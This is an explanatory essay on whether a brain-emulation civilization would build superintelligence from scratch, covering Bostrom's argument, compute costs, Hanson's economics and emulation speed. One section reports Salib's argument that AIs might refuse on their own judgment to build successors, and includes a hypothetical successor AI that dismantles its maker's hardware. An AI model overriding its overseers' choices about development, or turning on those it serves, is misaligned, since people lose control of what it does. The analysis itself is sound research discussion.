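# Would a civilization of brain emulations ever build superintelligence from scratch?

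## What is the second transition, and why is it expected?

The second transition is a hypothetical event in which a society run largely by digital copies of human minds builds a superintelligence from scratch. These copies, called whole brain emulations, are computer models of particular people's brains, detailed enough to think and act as those people would. *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) describes a process in which engineers would scan a brain, translate the scan into a model and run the model on a computer. Because an emulation would be software, anyone with the file and enough hardware could copy it, pause it or speed it up. If emulations came to do most of the world's work and hold much of its power, the world would have an emulation civilization. The first transition is the arrival of emulations and the economy they create.

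De novo AI is AI that people design or train from scratch, with no brain as the original. The chatbots and coding agents of 2026 belong here. Neuromorphic AI lies somewhere between: its designers study the brain and borrow some of its mechanisms, but they do not copy anyone in particular. (Chip engineers also use "neuromorphic" for hardware that imitates neurons, which is a separate matter.)

A superintelligence is a mind or system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, but writers define the threshold differently. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, suggests a gap as wide as the one between the most intelligent human and a mouse. He stipulates that speed alone does not count, so a person who thinks a thousand times faster is no more intelligent. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, define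 superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of humans. The choice matters for emulations because a million copies of good engineers, working together at high speed, might meet the DeepMind definition without including any mind more intelligent than the original engineers.

The hope that emulations would make a safer start goes back at least to 2009. Anna Salamon reports in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* that, in an informal poll at a Singularity Summit workshop that year, the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer entrance to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people in all areas). The participants were not a random sample. Salamon was already writing about the later generations of AGI that would follow, which would be "less humanlike" and which emulations would have to monitor.

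In 2026 AI is far ahead of brain emulation. AI has produced a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, one of several examples that Genewein and colleagues give. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human emulation a few decades away, with only basic models of worm and fly brains so far. The idea that emulation comes first is therefore a hypothesis, and any conclusion about a second transition depends on it.

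### From a copied brain to a designed mind

Emulation, neuromorphic AI and de novo AI are closer to regions on a scale than to separate kinds of thing. In a short essay, *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) described a spectrum from wholly unnatural techniques, such as those of early AI, through architectures closer to the brain, to emulation as the extreme of biological imitation.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it matches a brain's outputs, and an emulation only if it produces those outputs through the same internal causal dynamics, at a chosen level of biophysical detail. Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary, which can reproduce the writer's style and opinions. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the language model will most likely make one up,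 whereas an emulation would either retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

They also grade models along seven dimensions, including the accuracy of the wiring, the share of the brain's neurons in the model, the variety of cell types, and how well connections can change with experience. An ordinary artificial neural network sits near the bottom of most of these, with one type of neuron and no real wiring data. A model at the top has a complete and verified wiring map, diverse cells, and connections that grow and disappear as they do in living tissue. A model can score high on one dimension and low on another, so there are several gradients rather than one.

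Many intermediate systems could exist. A partial emulation is a working model of some part or mechanism of the brain, but not of a whole person. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that researchers are very unlikely to emulate a whole brain without making many partial emulations along the way. Eth also places a model of a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, between neuromorphic AI and emulation.

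An emulation can also move along the scale from the human end, as ordinary software replaces its parts. The employer of a faithfully emulated bookkeeper might replace the part that does arithmetic with a calculator routine, which is faster and makes no mistakes, then the part that drafts letters, then memory for names and figures, then vision. Kaj Sotala's essay *Technology will destroy human nature* quotes a similar scenario from Bostrom, in which people hand over one mental function after another to outside programs that have no consciousness, because hiring a module is always easier than having the skill. Replacing parts would presumably be simpler in an emulation than in a biological person, since the parts are already code.

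Some of the drift might happen even in emulations that nobody has edited. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 analysis, distinguishes the rules for how neurons fire from the rules for how their connections change over hours and days. The firing rules look fairly robust, but the rules for change look sensitive to small molecular differences. An emulation that got the rules for change slightly wrong would probably diverge from the original person much as people do under chronic drug exposure. It would be recognizable, but its learning, emotional regulation and personality would be altered.

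The usual definitions of de novo AI go by origin. The altered bookkeeper would never qualify under that test, because engineers began with a scan of a person, even if they later replaced every scanned part. Origin is easy to check, but it gives odd results. The fully rebuilt bookkeeper would be excluded even though it may have nothing human left in it. Engineers might also train a new neural network to reproduce an emulation's behavior, a process called distillation. That network would count as de novo AI, even though its whole purpose would be to think like one particular person.

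A more useful test, at least where danger is the concern, asks whether knowledge of human beings still predicts what the system will do. People expect emulations to be relatively safe because psychology would apply to them and because they would keep human values. An altered emulation that has lost both properties is no safer for having once been a person. On this test the number of replaced parts matters less than which parts they are. A bookkeeper with a synthetic visual system is still the bookkeeper; one with a synthetic system for forming goals may not be, even if everything else is original. (This supposes that brains come apart into such neat components, which nobody knows.)

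Eth expects an AGI to be least safe when it is only partly similar to the human brain. As similarity increases, expected safety first falls and then rises steeply, in a J-shaped curve. It falls because brainlike designs are messier and so harder to align, that is, to give the values their makers intend. It rises only when the system is so close to a real brain that it has human values too. The curve is a sketch of Eth's judgment and isn't based on data. But if its shape is roughly right, an emulation that gradually moves away from its original would lose safety fastest in the early steps. "De novo" is therefore best used only to describe a system's origin, with its danger assessed separately.

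### Bostrom's argument

The standard case for expecting a second transition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, whose fourteenth chapter asks whether it would be good to promote brain emulation. Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group on the book, gives a compact outline of that discussion. With a step that Eth spells out more fully, it goes like this:

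1. If emulations arrive before de novo AI, the arrival of machine intelligence may be safer.
2. De novo AI can ultimately be more powerful than emulations.
3. So an emulation civilization may later go through a further transition, to de novo AI, with dangers of its own.
4. If de novo AI comes first, emulations may still follow, but they add little danger, because something more powerful is already there.
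5. Emulation first therefore means two dangerous transitions, and AI first may mean only one.

Bostrom gives the opening step only qualified support. Emulations might be safer because people understand human performance better than that of a new kind of machine. But people would have much less idea how modified emulations would behave, and designers can aim to make an AI understandable. Emulations might also inherit human values. But copying someone's values could take a more exact emulation than copying their usefulness at work, so emulations could sell before they were exact enough to have those values, and humans often aren't very nice anyway. Finally, emulations might bring a slower takeoff, a more gradual rise from human-level to far greater intelligence. That would give people more chance to keep control, but it would also make it likelier that many rival powers emerge, which Bostrom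 counts as a drawback. Grace doubts that emulations would slow the takeoff, and sees a particular reason to expect abrupt progress with them.

In Grace's outline, emulation probably reduces the risk from the first transition, but its overall effect on risk is unclear once the second is included. Bostrom gives reasons to think the second transition would be milder than the arrival of AI among unassisted humans, which is part of why the overall effect is unclear.

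The count in the last step is also questionable. Developing AI first means one transition only if the first powerful AI, or whoever controls it, stays in charge of what comes next. Genewein and colleagues think that even without emulations there may not be a single transformative step, and suggest a series of transformative changes as AI continues past human level. If so, the AI-first path also has further transitions, and the comparison is no longer two against one. Bostrom's asymmetry would then have to rest on how dangerous the transitions are, which is much harder to estimate than how many there are.

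Bostrom's critics do not usually dispute that the second transition would come. Eth reads Bostrom as initially ambivalent about the order and later leaning towards de novo AI before emulations, and argues for the opposite order. But Eth also expects de novo AI to follow emulations, and expects that shift to be much riskier than the arrival of emulations. The disagreement is over whether emulations would be better able than biological humans to manage it.

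### What has to be true for the second transition to happen

The argument that an emulation civilization will face de novo AI because such AI can be more powerful depends on three separate premises: de novo AI can ultimately become more capable than anything that starts as a human brain, someone will build it, and nothing else will take its place.

Eth argues that the architecture of the human brain constrains an emulation but not de novo AI, so the upper limit for de novo AI is "presumably" higher and its path of improvement steeper. The hedge is fair, because nobody has proved this and emulations share several of the advantages that people cite for machines over brains. Bostrom's 2009 essay lists processing speed (an artificial neuron can operate a million times faster than a biological one) and easy copying, and an emulation could in principle benefit from both. The remaining advantages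 are better architectures and better learning algorithms, which Bostrom thought were harder to predict but possibly more important than raw speed and memory.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* notes that evolution shaped the brain under severe physical limits, that chemistry restricts its learning rules, and that much of its computation serves functions abstract thought does not need. A faithful emulation inherits all of this. The paper also cites an estimate of about 10¹⁵ operations per second for the brain's cognitive work, roughly a thousand times less than a detailed biophysical simulation would use. This suggests, but does not guarantee, that a leaner system could do the same thinking. These points concern efficiency rather than maximum capability, but the two are linked when hardware is limited, because a leaner design can do more thinking on the same machines.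 The premise looks likely to be true, though it compares advanced de novo AI with advanced emulations, and nobody has seen either.

The premise that someone will build AGI gets less attention than it should. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon argues that if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster, so emulation is "not a stable state". But Salamon allows that emulation could lead either to AGI or to a stable end to the research.

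Chalmers argues that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that prevents intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent beings. Defeaters include disasters, disinclination and active prevention. Chalmers notes that humans or their successors might decide that an explosion of intelligence would be a bad thing and stop the research that leads to it. In Chalmers's view, nothing internal to AI rules this out, so one has to judge its likelihood on other grounds. However, one capable group needs to succeed only once, so de novo superintelligence will remain unbuilt only if every such group refrains or fails for as long as the civilization lasts.

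The remaining premise is that nothing else will take the place of de novo AI. This premise is easy to miss because the two-transition story includes only two kinds of mind, but an emulation civilization would have more options. Its members could turn themselves into enhanced emulations, which think better than the people they came from, and continue until some were superintelligent. Or the brain research that produced emulations could lead to neuromorphic AI, which might reach superintelligence before any from-scratch design did. In either case, the civilization would already have superintelligence and might have little use for de novo AI.

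An emulation civilization might avoid the second transition, or change its character, in three ways. It could ban de novo superintelligence, or it could substitute either self-enhancement or neuromorphic AI for it. All three are possible even if de novo AI has the higher ceiling, but a higher ceiling makes the two substitutes less secure. As long as the best possible de novo mind would be more capable than the best enhanced emulation, somebody may want that extra capability. A substitute then holds only if closing the gap is not worth the trouble or if the most capable existing minds can stop anyone who tries.

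## Would emulations have any reason to build minds from scratch?

Members of an emulation civilization would have a practical reason to want minds built from scratch long before any of them cared about the highest possible intelligence. Emulated people would be expensive to run, and a designed mind without the brain's inefficiencies might do the same work for much less.

### The computing bill

Nobody knows how much biological detail a faithful emulation needs, so estimates of the computing power required vary enormously. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a 2008 roadmap that gives a range of 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations per second for a human brain (an operation is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication). For more usable estimates, they calculate the computing power needed for two designs. The first, which needs less computing power, treats each neuron as a simple unit that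 sums its inputs and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The second divides each neuron into five compartments, applies the standard equations for nerve impulses to each, and lets synapses, the connections between neurons, briefly strengthen or weaken after use.

Their data imply that the detailed design needs 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations per second to run a human brain at normal speed. Synapses account for about 98 percent of that, because there are some 170 trillion of them and each needs about 80,000 operations per second. Even this design leaves out the long-term changes that lasting memories depend on, so the emulated person could not form new ones.

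The much lower figure of 10¹⁵ for the brain's cognitive work comes from Joe Carlsmith's 2020 study for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which estimates the computing power a machine would need to match the brain's abilities, however the machine works inside. Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough, and that there is less than a 10 percent chance that the task needs more than 10²¹. Both estimates assume the right software, which may be very hard to create.

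The method Carlsmith trusts most estimates the computation needed to model the brain by counting signals. The brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each neuron fires perhaps 0.1 to 1 times per second, so the synapses together receive between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ impulses per second. If each impulse takes 1 to 100 operations to model, the total is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations per second. The operations needed to model when neurons fire fit within the same range. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and still calls the science "very far from settled".

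The two figures differ by a factor of 14,000, but much of that gap comes from unnecessary updates. The detailed design updates every synapse 10,000 times per second, although a typical neuron fires only about once per second, so nearly all of these updates happen when no impulse has arrived. A 2026 analysis of emulation's likely role in the AI transition recalculates the requirement for a program that updates a synapse only when an impulse arrives, stores numbers less precisely, and includes the missing long-term learning. This program would need between 3 × 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second.

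| System | Operations per second | Multiple of Carlsmith's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed emulation, every synapse updated at every step | 1.4 × 10¹⁹ | 14,000 |
| Emulation with long-term learning, synapses updated only on impulses | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ | 300 to 1,000 |
| Any system that matches the brain's cognitive work | 10¹⁵ | 1 |

After these savings, the bottleneck is memory, because the computer must hold the state of every synapse whether or not it is active. In the 2026 analysis's central case, one emulation needs 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, at about $40,000 an hour. The same chips could run between 1,250 and 2,500 copies of a leading language model. Prices would have to fall a long way before an emulation economy could exist, but cheaper chips would make both kinds of mind cheaper to run, so the ratio between their costs could persist.

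It is harder to say how much of the remaining gap would favor a designed mind. Carlsmith's main method is itself a way of modeling the brain cell by cell. If that little detail is enough to do the brain's work, a simplified emulation might also run on about 10¹⁵ operations per second. It might no longer be a good copy of the person, but that might not matter to an employer.

10¹⁵ is not a minimum either. Carlsmith compares the estimate to counting the bricks in an old bridge, which shows how many are enough to build one but not whether fewer would do. Neurons are noisy and often redundant, and evolution left other inefficiencies in the brain. Carlsmith finds such reasons to think a smaller figure would suffice more persuasive than the reasons to think a larger one is necessary. Someone designing a mind from scratch could avoid all of these inefficiencies, whereas someone simplifying an emulation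 could remove only some of them before it stopped being an emulation. The true gap is therefore probably large, though nobody can yet put a number on it.

### Who gains from a cheaper mind

In *The Age of Em* ("em" is short for emulation), the economist Robin Hanson describes an emulation civilization in more detail than anyone else has. In his scenario, as summarized in *Book Review: Age of Em* (Alexander, 2016), a company that needs a thousand programmers finds one excellent programmer and makes a thousand copies. The supply of skilled labor becomes practically unlimited, and wages fall to subsistence, which for an emulation is the rent on the hardware that runs it.

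That makes computation nearly the whole cost of labor. A firm whose designed minds did the same work on a hundredth of the hardware could undercut every competitor that still employed emulations, or do a hundred times as much for the same money. Much smaller savings would also be profitable. A reader commenting on *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's reply to the review, imagines an emulation that needs 10 percent less processing power than its rivals. Its copies take over an industry, and if they pay 5 percent of their wages to the researchers who made the improvement, those researchers collect 5 percent of the industry's wage bill until someone does better.

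But that comment is about an improved emulation. The market would reward a cheaper mind wherever it came from, and the quickest savings would probably come from removing traits from emulated people. A commenter on another of Hanson's essays, *Can Human-Like Software Win?*, suggests an emulated helpline worker who no longer minds insults, and a programmer with no sex drive or wish for personal glory. Alexander expects employers to keep making such changes until the emulations are "effectively inhuman".

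Hanson thinks there is less to trim than this suggests. Human habits and mental modules exist because they helped people's ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to "repair, reform, and repurpose them" than to discard them and start again. For example, workers who take breaks get more done, and people whose minds wander sometimes notice problems they would miss if they stayed focused.

So the cost of hardware is a good reason to build cheaper workers, but only an indirect reason to build superintelligence from scratch. Trimming an emulation can only save so much, because the result is still organized like a brain, and further savings eventually require a different design. Once somebody has a competent design that uses a hundredth of the hardware, they can use the rest to run a bigger version. The bigger version might not be superintelligent, but somebody would surely try it.

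### Hanson's ten months

Even a profitable design can take a long time to find. Hanson has argued that human-level AI built from scratch would lag well behind emulations, basing his estimate partly on an informal survey. According to Alexander, Hanson asked experienced AI researchers how far their own field had come towards human-level ability in the past twenty years. They typically answered 5 to 10 percent, a rate at which reaching human level would take two to four centuries in total.

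Hanson then converts years into doublings of the world economy. The economy doubles roughly every fifteen years, mostly through innovation, so three centuries amount to twenty doublings. If AI advances in step with innovation generally, progress toward human-level AI depends on how many times the economy doubles, however long that takes. Suppose emulations arrive with ten doublings left. Their economy might double every month, in which case human-level AI would follow ten months later.

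Hanson expects most emulations to run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into each doubling, so they would experience those ten months as at least a thousand years. The era would last longer if half of all growth came from making more emulations rather than from new ideas, because ten steps of innovation would then take twenty doublings.

Some people reply that the era would be over almost at once. Imagine a million copies of the best AI researchers, each a hundred times as good as the average and running at a million times human speed. Until recently the world had perhaps a thousand average AI researchers. Research would then go a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second. Hanson has four objections:

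- An emulation that runs a million times faster costs at least a million times as much. A million of them are equivalent to a trillion human workers, and the economy would have to grow a great deal before it could spare so many for one project.
- Fast copies would speed up every field that doesn't depend on slow physical processes, so AI research would gain only modestly on the rest of the economy.
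- People differ far more in what they turn out to have published than in what anyone could have predicted beforehand. Copying a star and assigning the copies to new problems would not buy a hundred times the average output.
- Most innovation comes from outside formal research, and fields depend on each other. Where economists have measured the effect of adding researchers, progress looks more like the square root of their number.

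These objections dispose of the tenth of a second, but the square-root rule still allows a large jump. Take a research effort a million times larger than the original thousand people, which is a billion researchers at ordinary human speed. By Hanson's rule they would work a thousand times as fast. The 150 years of work left at the halfway point would take about eight weeks. (Hanson's ten months already includes a speedup of 180, the ratio of fifteen years to one month, so the billion researchers add a further factor of five or six.)

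A billion researchers would be one worker in ten in an emulated population of ten billion, but only one in a thousand in a population of a trillion. In Alexander's summary of the book, the population may reach the trillions within a few years. Growing from ten billion to a trillion takes between six and seven doublings, or a little over half a year at Hanson's rate. A society that waited until the research took only a thousandth of its labor would therefore get human-level AI after eight or nine months, hardly sooner than Hanson says. One that was willing to commit a tenth of its labor from the start would need only about two months.

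The square-root rule is also open to doubt. Alexander looked up the study that Hanson's book cites for diminishing returns and found that it related crop productivity to government spending on agricultural research. If returns in AI research are better than that, the era would be shorter. But it could be longer if early emulations aren't fast. The 2026 analysis estimates that communication delays between chips would limit them to about five times human speed on current hardware. Emulated researchers would also have to share those chips with their AI experiments.

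Hanson's estimate of centuries is weaker. He held a similar view for years. In 2019, he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that AI was at least a century away, and perhaps several. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gives 2150 as the likely earliest date for AGI and explains that impressive demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. One batch of these persuaded him to leave physics for AI research in 1983.

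This time, rapid progress followed the demonstrations. Alexander later pointed out in *My AI Opinions* that AI had gone from "dumber than a child" to expert level in many domains within a few years. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against the previous eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, had underestimated AI the most, and AI experts had also expected slower progress than occurred. Forecasts of centuries implied far slower progress than either group had expected.

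The conversion from years into doublings has also failed, which matters more for an emulation economy. Between 2016, when Alexander reviewed the book, and 2026, the world economy completed about two-thirds of a doubling at Hanson's rate. On his scale, AI should have covered about a thirtieth of the distance to human level in that time, but it has covered much more. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, yet they still consider 4 to 5 percent a year a reasonable baseline for economic growth over the next ten to fifteen years. If AI can advance this far while the economy grows so slowly, we can infer little about how long the emulations' era will last from the number of doublings left when they arrive.

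In a world where emulations come first, de novo AI might have met an obstacle that nobody in our world has found yet, and then a slow estimate could be right. Or people might have deliberately held AI back. In that case, much of the necessary knowledge would already exist when the first emulations started work, and the delay could be very short.

Hanson's argument concerns how long the interval before the second transition would last, and it isn't evidence against the transition itself. In a talk that shares the title of his book *The Age of Em*, he says monthly doubling would continue for a year or two until, plausibly, "something else would happen". In Alexander's reading, that could be superintelligent AI, a catastrophe or some other change too strange to forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, in a comment under the review, assumes that emulations would build de novo superintelligence after those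 two years. Even Hanson's own figure for the interval is less than a year.

### Workers who would lose their place

Emulations would have come to dominate the economy by doing human jobs more cheaply than humans. De novo AI could then undercut emulations in the same way, and they would have more to lose than humans did. A biological worker who loses a job still has a body and, in Hanson's scenario, probably some savings that grow with the economy, but an emulation on subsistence wages that stops earning cannot pay for its hardware and stops running.

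Hanson doubts that the replacement would be complete. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he argues that emulations are such close substitutes for humans that if they are much better at any jobs, they are probably better at nearly all of them. When machines are very different from humans, humans and machines are each more likely to keep many of the jobs they do best. AI built from scratch would presumably be very different from emulations too, so emulations might keep a share of the work.

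*Can Human-Like Software Win?* adds that human minds have been losing ground to computers partly because they run on brains, which hardly improve, while chips improve quickly. Emulation would remove that handicap. Human-like minds also fit well with the language, firms, law and government that people have built around themselves. In two informal polls that Hanson ran on Twitter in August 2017, only a quarter of respondents expected human-like software to lose badly to the kinds of software then familiar. Respondents' main reason for expecting it to lose eventually was that wholly new kinds of software would appear.

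Hanson thought this reflected a vague belief in change rather than any specific weakness of human-like minds. The respondents' view looks more plausible now than it did in August 2017, when general-purpose language models did not exist. These models now handle many of the tasks where human-like minds were supposed to be safest from competition. They learn from human writing, so they too fit a world organized around human language.

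Even if Hanson is right and emulations permanently keep a third of all paid work, someone still has to build the minds that do the other two-thirds. Having tasks that suit human-like minds gives emulations less reason to fear de novo AI, but it doesn't reduce employers' reason to want it. It could even make emulations less worried about the research.

Also, only some people would have reason to fear replacement. Emulated workers would lose, while the owners of firms and hardware would gain. In Hanson's scenario, many of those owners are biological humans living on their investments. An emulation civilization could exist only if biological workers had already failed to stop emulations from replacing them.

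Copying makes individual reluctance even less of an obstacle. Alexander observes that an emulation economy can ignore the moral horror of 99 percent of the population by copying people from the other 1 percent. A laboratory that wanted to build de novo AI would need only one talented researcher who didn't mind doing it and enough hardware to run a million copies.

### Fear of the successor

Emulations might also hold back because a more capable mind could turn against them. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib argues that an AI considering whether to build a more capable AI faces the same danger that humans face when they build AI. Most of his argument carries over to emulations. Salib imagines an AI with the goal of making paper clips that builds a stronger system to collect steel. The new system then starts to dismantle the hardware its maker runs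 on.

Training the successor with the same reward may not help. Suppose that training rewarded the first system for making paper clips, but it came to value bending metal instead. It trains a successor with the same reward, and the successor discovers that casting clips is more efficient and comes to value casting. The successor is better by the original standard but a disaster by the first system's values. To prevent this, the first system would have to find its own goals among billions of numbers and copy them into the successor, and nobody knows how to do that.

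Emulations would find it no easier than AIs to build a mind that shares their goals. Salib describes human goals as complex, ill-defined and not transparent to the people who have them. An emulated engineer would inherit such goals, stored in trillions of synapses, and would not even have a written reward function to copy as a first attempt.

Salib argues that whether such a fear would stop an AI depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: recognizing the danger, building something more capable than itself, and aligning what it builds. An AI that can align successors before it can build them never has to stop. But Salib thinks AIs will most likely acquire the abilities in the order listed, because each seems to require most of the one before. An AI that recognized the danger and could build a successor but not align it would choose to wait, and Salib predicts that progress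 would then level off near human ability, at least if the AIs had any say. Emulated AI researchers would know the arguments about risk from their biological lives, and they might soon be in the same position, able to build de novo AI but not to align it.

The opposite view is more common. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, from the If Anyone Builds It website, argues that AIs that can improve themselves probably will, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more intelligence. But emulations would be people, so how people behave now is better evidence than an argument about AIs in general. In 2026, people are still building more capable AI, even though they understand the danger and have not solved alignment. Salib knows that this is awkward and explains it as an arms race, in which each company or country fears that its rivals will continue.

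Unlike biological people, emulations who needed more work done could copy an existing emulation instead of designing a new kind of mind. Salib doubts that copying is entirely safe, because a copy whose goals refer to itself becomes a competitor, and because large groups often act in ways that none of their members intended. A thousand copies of a colleague would still be easier to predict than a new kind of mind. But they would need a thousand emulations' worth of hardware, so copying would not solve the cost problem that made designed minds attractive.

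The reason for caution could also be temporary. Salib concedes that an AI that could align its successor perfectly might accept being replaced. Emulated researchers would presumably work on alignment too, and if they succeeded, they would lose their main objection to building a successor. The second transition would then happen later and more safely.

Until then, whether caution spreads from individuals to a society depends on what each party expects the others to do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does best to build whatever the others do, so everyone builds even though all would prefer that nobody did. Salib suggests that AI development may be closer to a stag hunt, a game with two stable outcomes. Each party has to build in self-defense if everyone else is building, but does best to refrain if nobody else is, because its own AI might destroy it. Caution can therefore last in a stag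 hunt, but only while each party trusts the others not to build.

Salib thinks AIs could manage this better than humans because they might be able to show each other their code, exact copies could predict one another, and there might be very few of them. Showing code would help emulations little, because a rival cannot read a brain scan. There would also be many emulations, although most might be copies of a few exceptional people. Hanson expects the copies of one person to form clans that act together in politics and law, which would reduce the number of parties to any agreement. Kokotajlo is more pessimistic. High speed would make it easier for emulations to take safety seriously, but he expects fierce competition between them, and expects some competitors to be modified to have unethical values.

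A billion copies of one cautious engineer might well all refrain from building a mind from scratch, since each could guess what the others would do. They would be much less able to predict the copies of a bolder engineer at another firm, and they could not make that firm stop without an enforced ban.

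## Could emulations enhance themselves into superintelligence?

An emulation civilization might try to reach superintelligence by improving its existing emulated people instead of designing a new kind of mind. It could run them faster, run many copies of them, or alter them to think better. The first two need only hardware. Altering them to think better needs knowledge about brains that nobody has yet, but it could produce a mind that understands things the original person never would.

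### Running faster

The 2026 estimate that emulations could run at about five times human speed is based on how long the chips take to compute each step. A detailed emulation advances in steps of 100 microseconds of brain time. In each step, every chip updates its own neurons, exchanges impulses with the other chips and waits for them all to finish. The chips have 100 microseconds to complete a step at human speed, and 20 at five times human speed. If 20,000 chips share one brain, each holds about 4.3 million neurons and needs about 11 microseconds to update them, which leaves about 9 for exchanging impulses and waiting. At ten times human speed, the updating alone would take longer than the 10 microseconds available.

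More chips would shorten the updating, because each would hold fewer neurons, but they would make the emulation more expensive and would not make messages travel faster. A round trip across the network takes about a microsecond, which is all the time available for each step at a hundred times human speed. This design therefore could not run that fast, however many chips it used. Even five times human speed is a projection; a 2024 simulation of 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips ran at about 1/120 of real time.

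Hanson expects a typical emulation to run about a thousand times as fast as a human, and expects the cost of running one to stay roughly proportional to its speed up to at least a million times human speed. *Scales*, a chapter of his book, derives the million-fold figure from the speed of electronics. A biological neuron takes at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in one and a half trillionths of a second. If a program could work out whether a neuron fires in 10,000 of these switching cycles, the emulation would run about a million times as fast as a brain. Signals would keep up because they travel along a circuit board at about half the speed of light, at least a million times as fast as nerve impulses. Hanson adds that expensive energy or cooling could lower the limit.

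Most of the gap between five and a thousand comes from different assumptions about hardware. Hanson imagines very parallel machines built specially for emulation, in which each neuron has something close to its own circuit. In the 2026 estimate, a general-purpose chip simulates millions of neurons in turn. Hanson's thousandfold speed depends more on having a huge number of circuits than on using exotic ones. An ordinary processor runs at about two billion cycles per second, so 10,000 cycles take 5 microseconds, which is still 4,000 times faster than a neuron.

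Distance is another difficulty. At a thousand times human speed, a step lasts a tenth of a microsecond, in which a signal at half the speed of light covers 15 meters. If every part of the machine must receive signals from every other part at each step, the whole emulation must fit in a room and its network must add almost no delay. But that requirement is probably too strict, because the brain's own wiring is slow. An impulse traveling at 10 meters per second takes 10 milliseconds to cross 10 centimeters of brain, which gives the emulation a hundred steps to deliver it. Only messages between close neighbors need to arrive sooner, and designers could put those neighbors on the same chip.

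The two sides also disagree about memory. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* explains that in Hanson's model, an emulation at half speed needs half the computing power but the same amount of memory. Slowing down saves money until memory becomes the main cost, which happens at one ten-billionth of human speed in Hanson's middle estimate. In the 2026 estimate, memory is already the main cost at normal human speed, presumably because that design keeps every synapse in the chips' fastest and most expensive memory. The 20,000 chips it needs for storage have about four times the computing power a human-speed emulation would use, so running at four times human speed would cost little extra, but going much faster would require a different machine.

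Nobody has built Hanson's machines, but they violate no known law of physics, and a civilization that spent most of its income on running emulations would have a strong incentive to try to build them. Five times human speed is better seen as a starting point than a limit.

Even a small speed advantage is valuable. Sotala (2012) points out in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* that a mind running 10 percent faster gains more than an extra month every year. But Hanson expects emulated minds to become inflexible with experience, as other complex adaptive systems do, and to stop being competitive within a few subjective centuries. At a thousand times human speed, three subjective centuries pass in less than four months. A younger copy would then have to take over and learn what the old one knew.

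### Running more copies

Copying an emulation adds workers, but how much they speed up a project depends on how much of the work they can share. Sotala cites Amdahl's law from computer science. If n processors can share a fraction f of a job, they finish the whole job 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times as fast as one processor. Suppose a million copies of an emulated researcher can share 95 percent of a project, but the other 5 percent is a chain of steps that each depend on the one before. The copies will finish only about 20 times as fast as one copy working alone. Running them all at five times human speed shortens the chain too, so they finish about 100 times as fast as one copy at human speed.

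This understates what copying can do, because people with more processors usually take on bigger problems. A million copies might not answer one question much faster than a thousand would, but they could examine a thousand times as many possible answers.

Copying could also improve an average hour's work. People work worse when they are tired, distracted or bored. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests saving an emulation's state regularly, finding the moment when it worked best, and starting a fresh copy from that moment for each short task. When the copy finishes, its operator deletes it and reuses the hardware. For a longer job, one copy would first learn the background, and the operator would save it again as the new starting point. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour, provided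 the emulations accept deletion. Hanson estimates that similar short-lived copies would save a factor of two or three.

A gain of that size matters a lot to an employer, but it only makes every hour as good as the person's best hour. Fast copies working together might still meet the Google DeepMind report's definition of superintelligence. They would not meet Chalmers's, which requires intelligence as far above ours as ours is above a mouse's, because adding more human-level minds would not close that gap, just as adding more mice would not produce human intelligence.

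### Altering the brain

Shulman suggests that engineers could change an emulation's software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes. Shulman expects most such changes to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill, though a few might make it more productive. A simulated drug can work only if the model includes whatever the drug acts on. Most drugs would have nothing to change in an emulation that represents each synapse with a few numbers and leaves out the chemistry.

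Engineers would not be limited to imitating medicine. *Should We Shred Whole-Brain Emulation?*, an online discussion about how easily people could modify emulations, points out that engineers could make any neuron fire at any time and set the number of receptors on a cell to values that never occur in nature. Genetic changes are hard to imitate because many genes affect intelligence by shaping how a brain grows. An adult emulation has already grown, so engineers might have to simulate a childhood to get the full effect.

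They could also add neural tissue. According to the same discussion, no one has ever added a section to a living brain, and a surgeon who tried would have to restore blood flow, balance the supporting cells and connect new fibers to the existing ones. In an emulation, all of this is done by editing data, and the hard part is knowing what to connect to what.

New cortex added to an emulation might partly organize itself to use whatever signals it received. Sotala and Valpola (2012) argue in *Coalescing Minds* that nearly all of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, processes information using variations of one general procedure. When experimenters redirected signals from the eyes into the hearing areas of young animals, those areas developed visual representations. Mice born with an added gene for a light-sensitive pigment developed color vision like that of primates, although no mouse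 brain had received such signals before.

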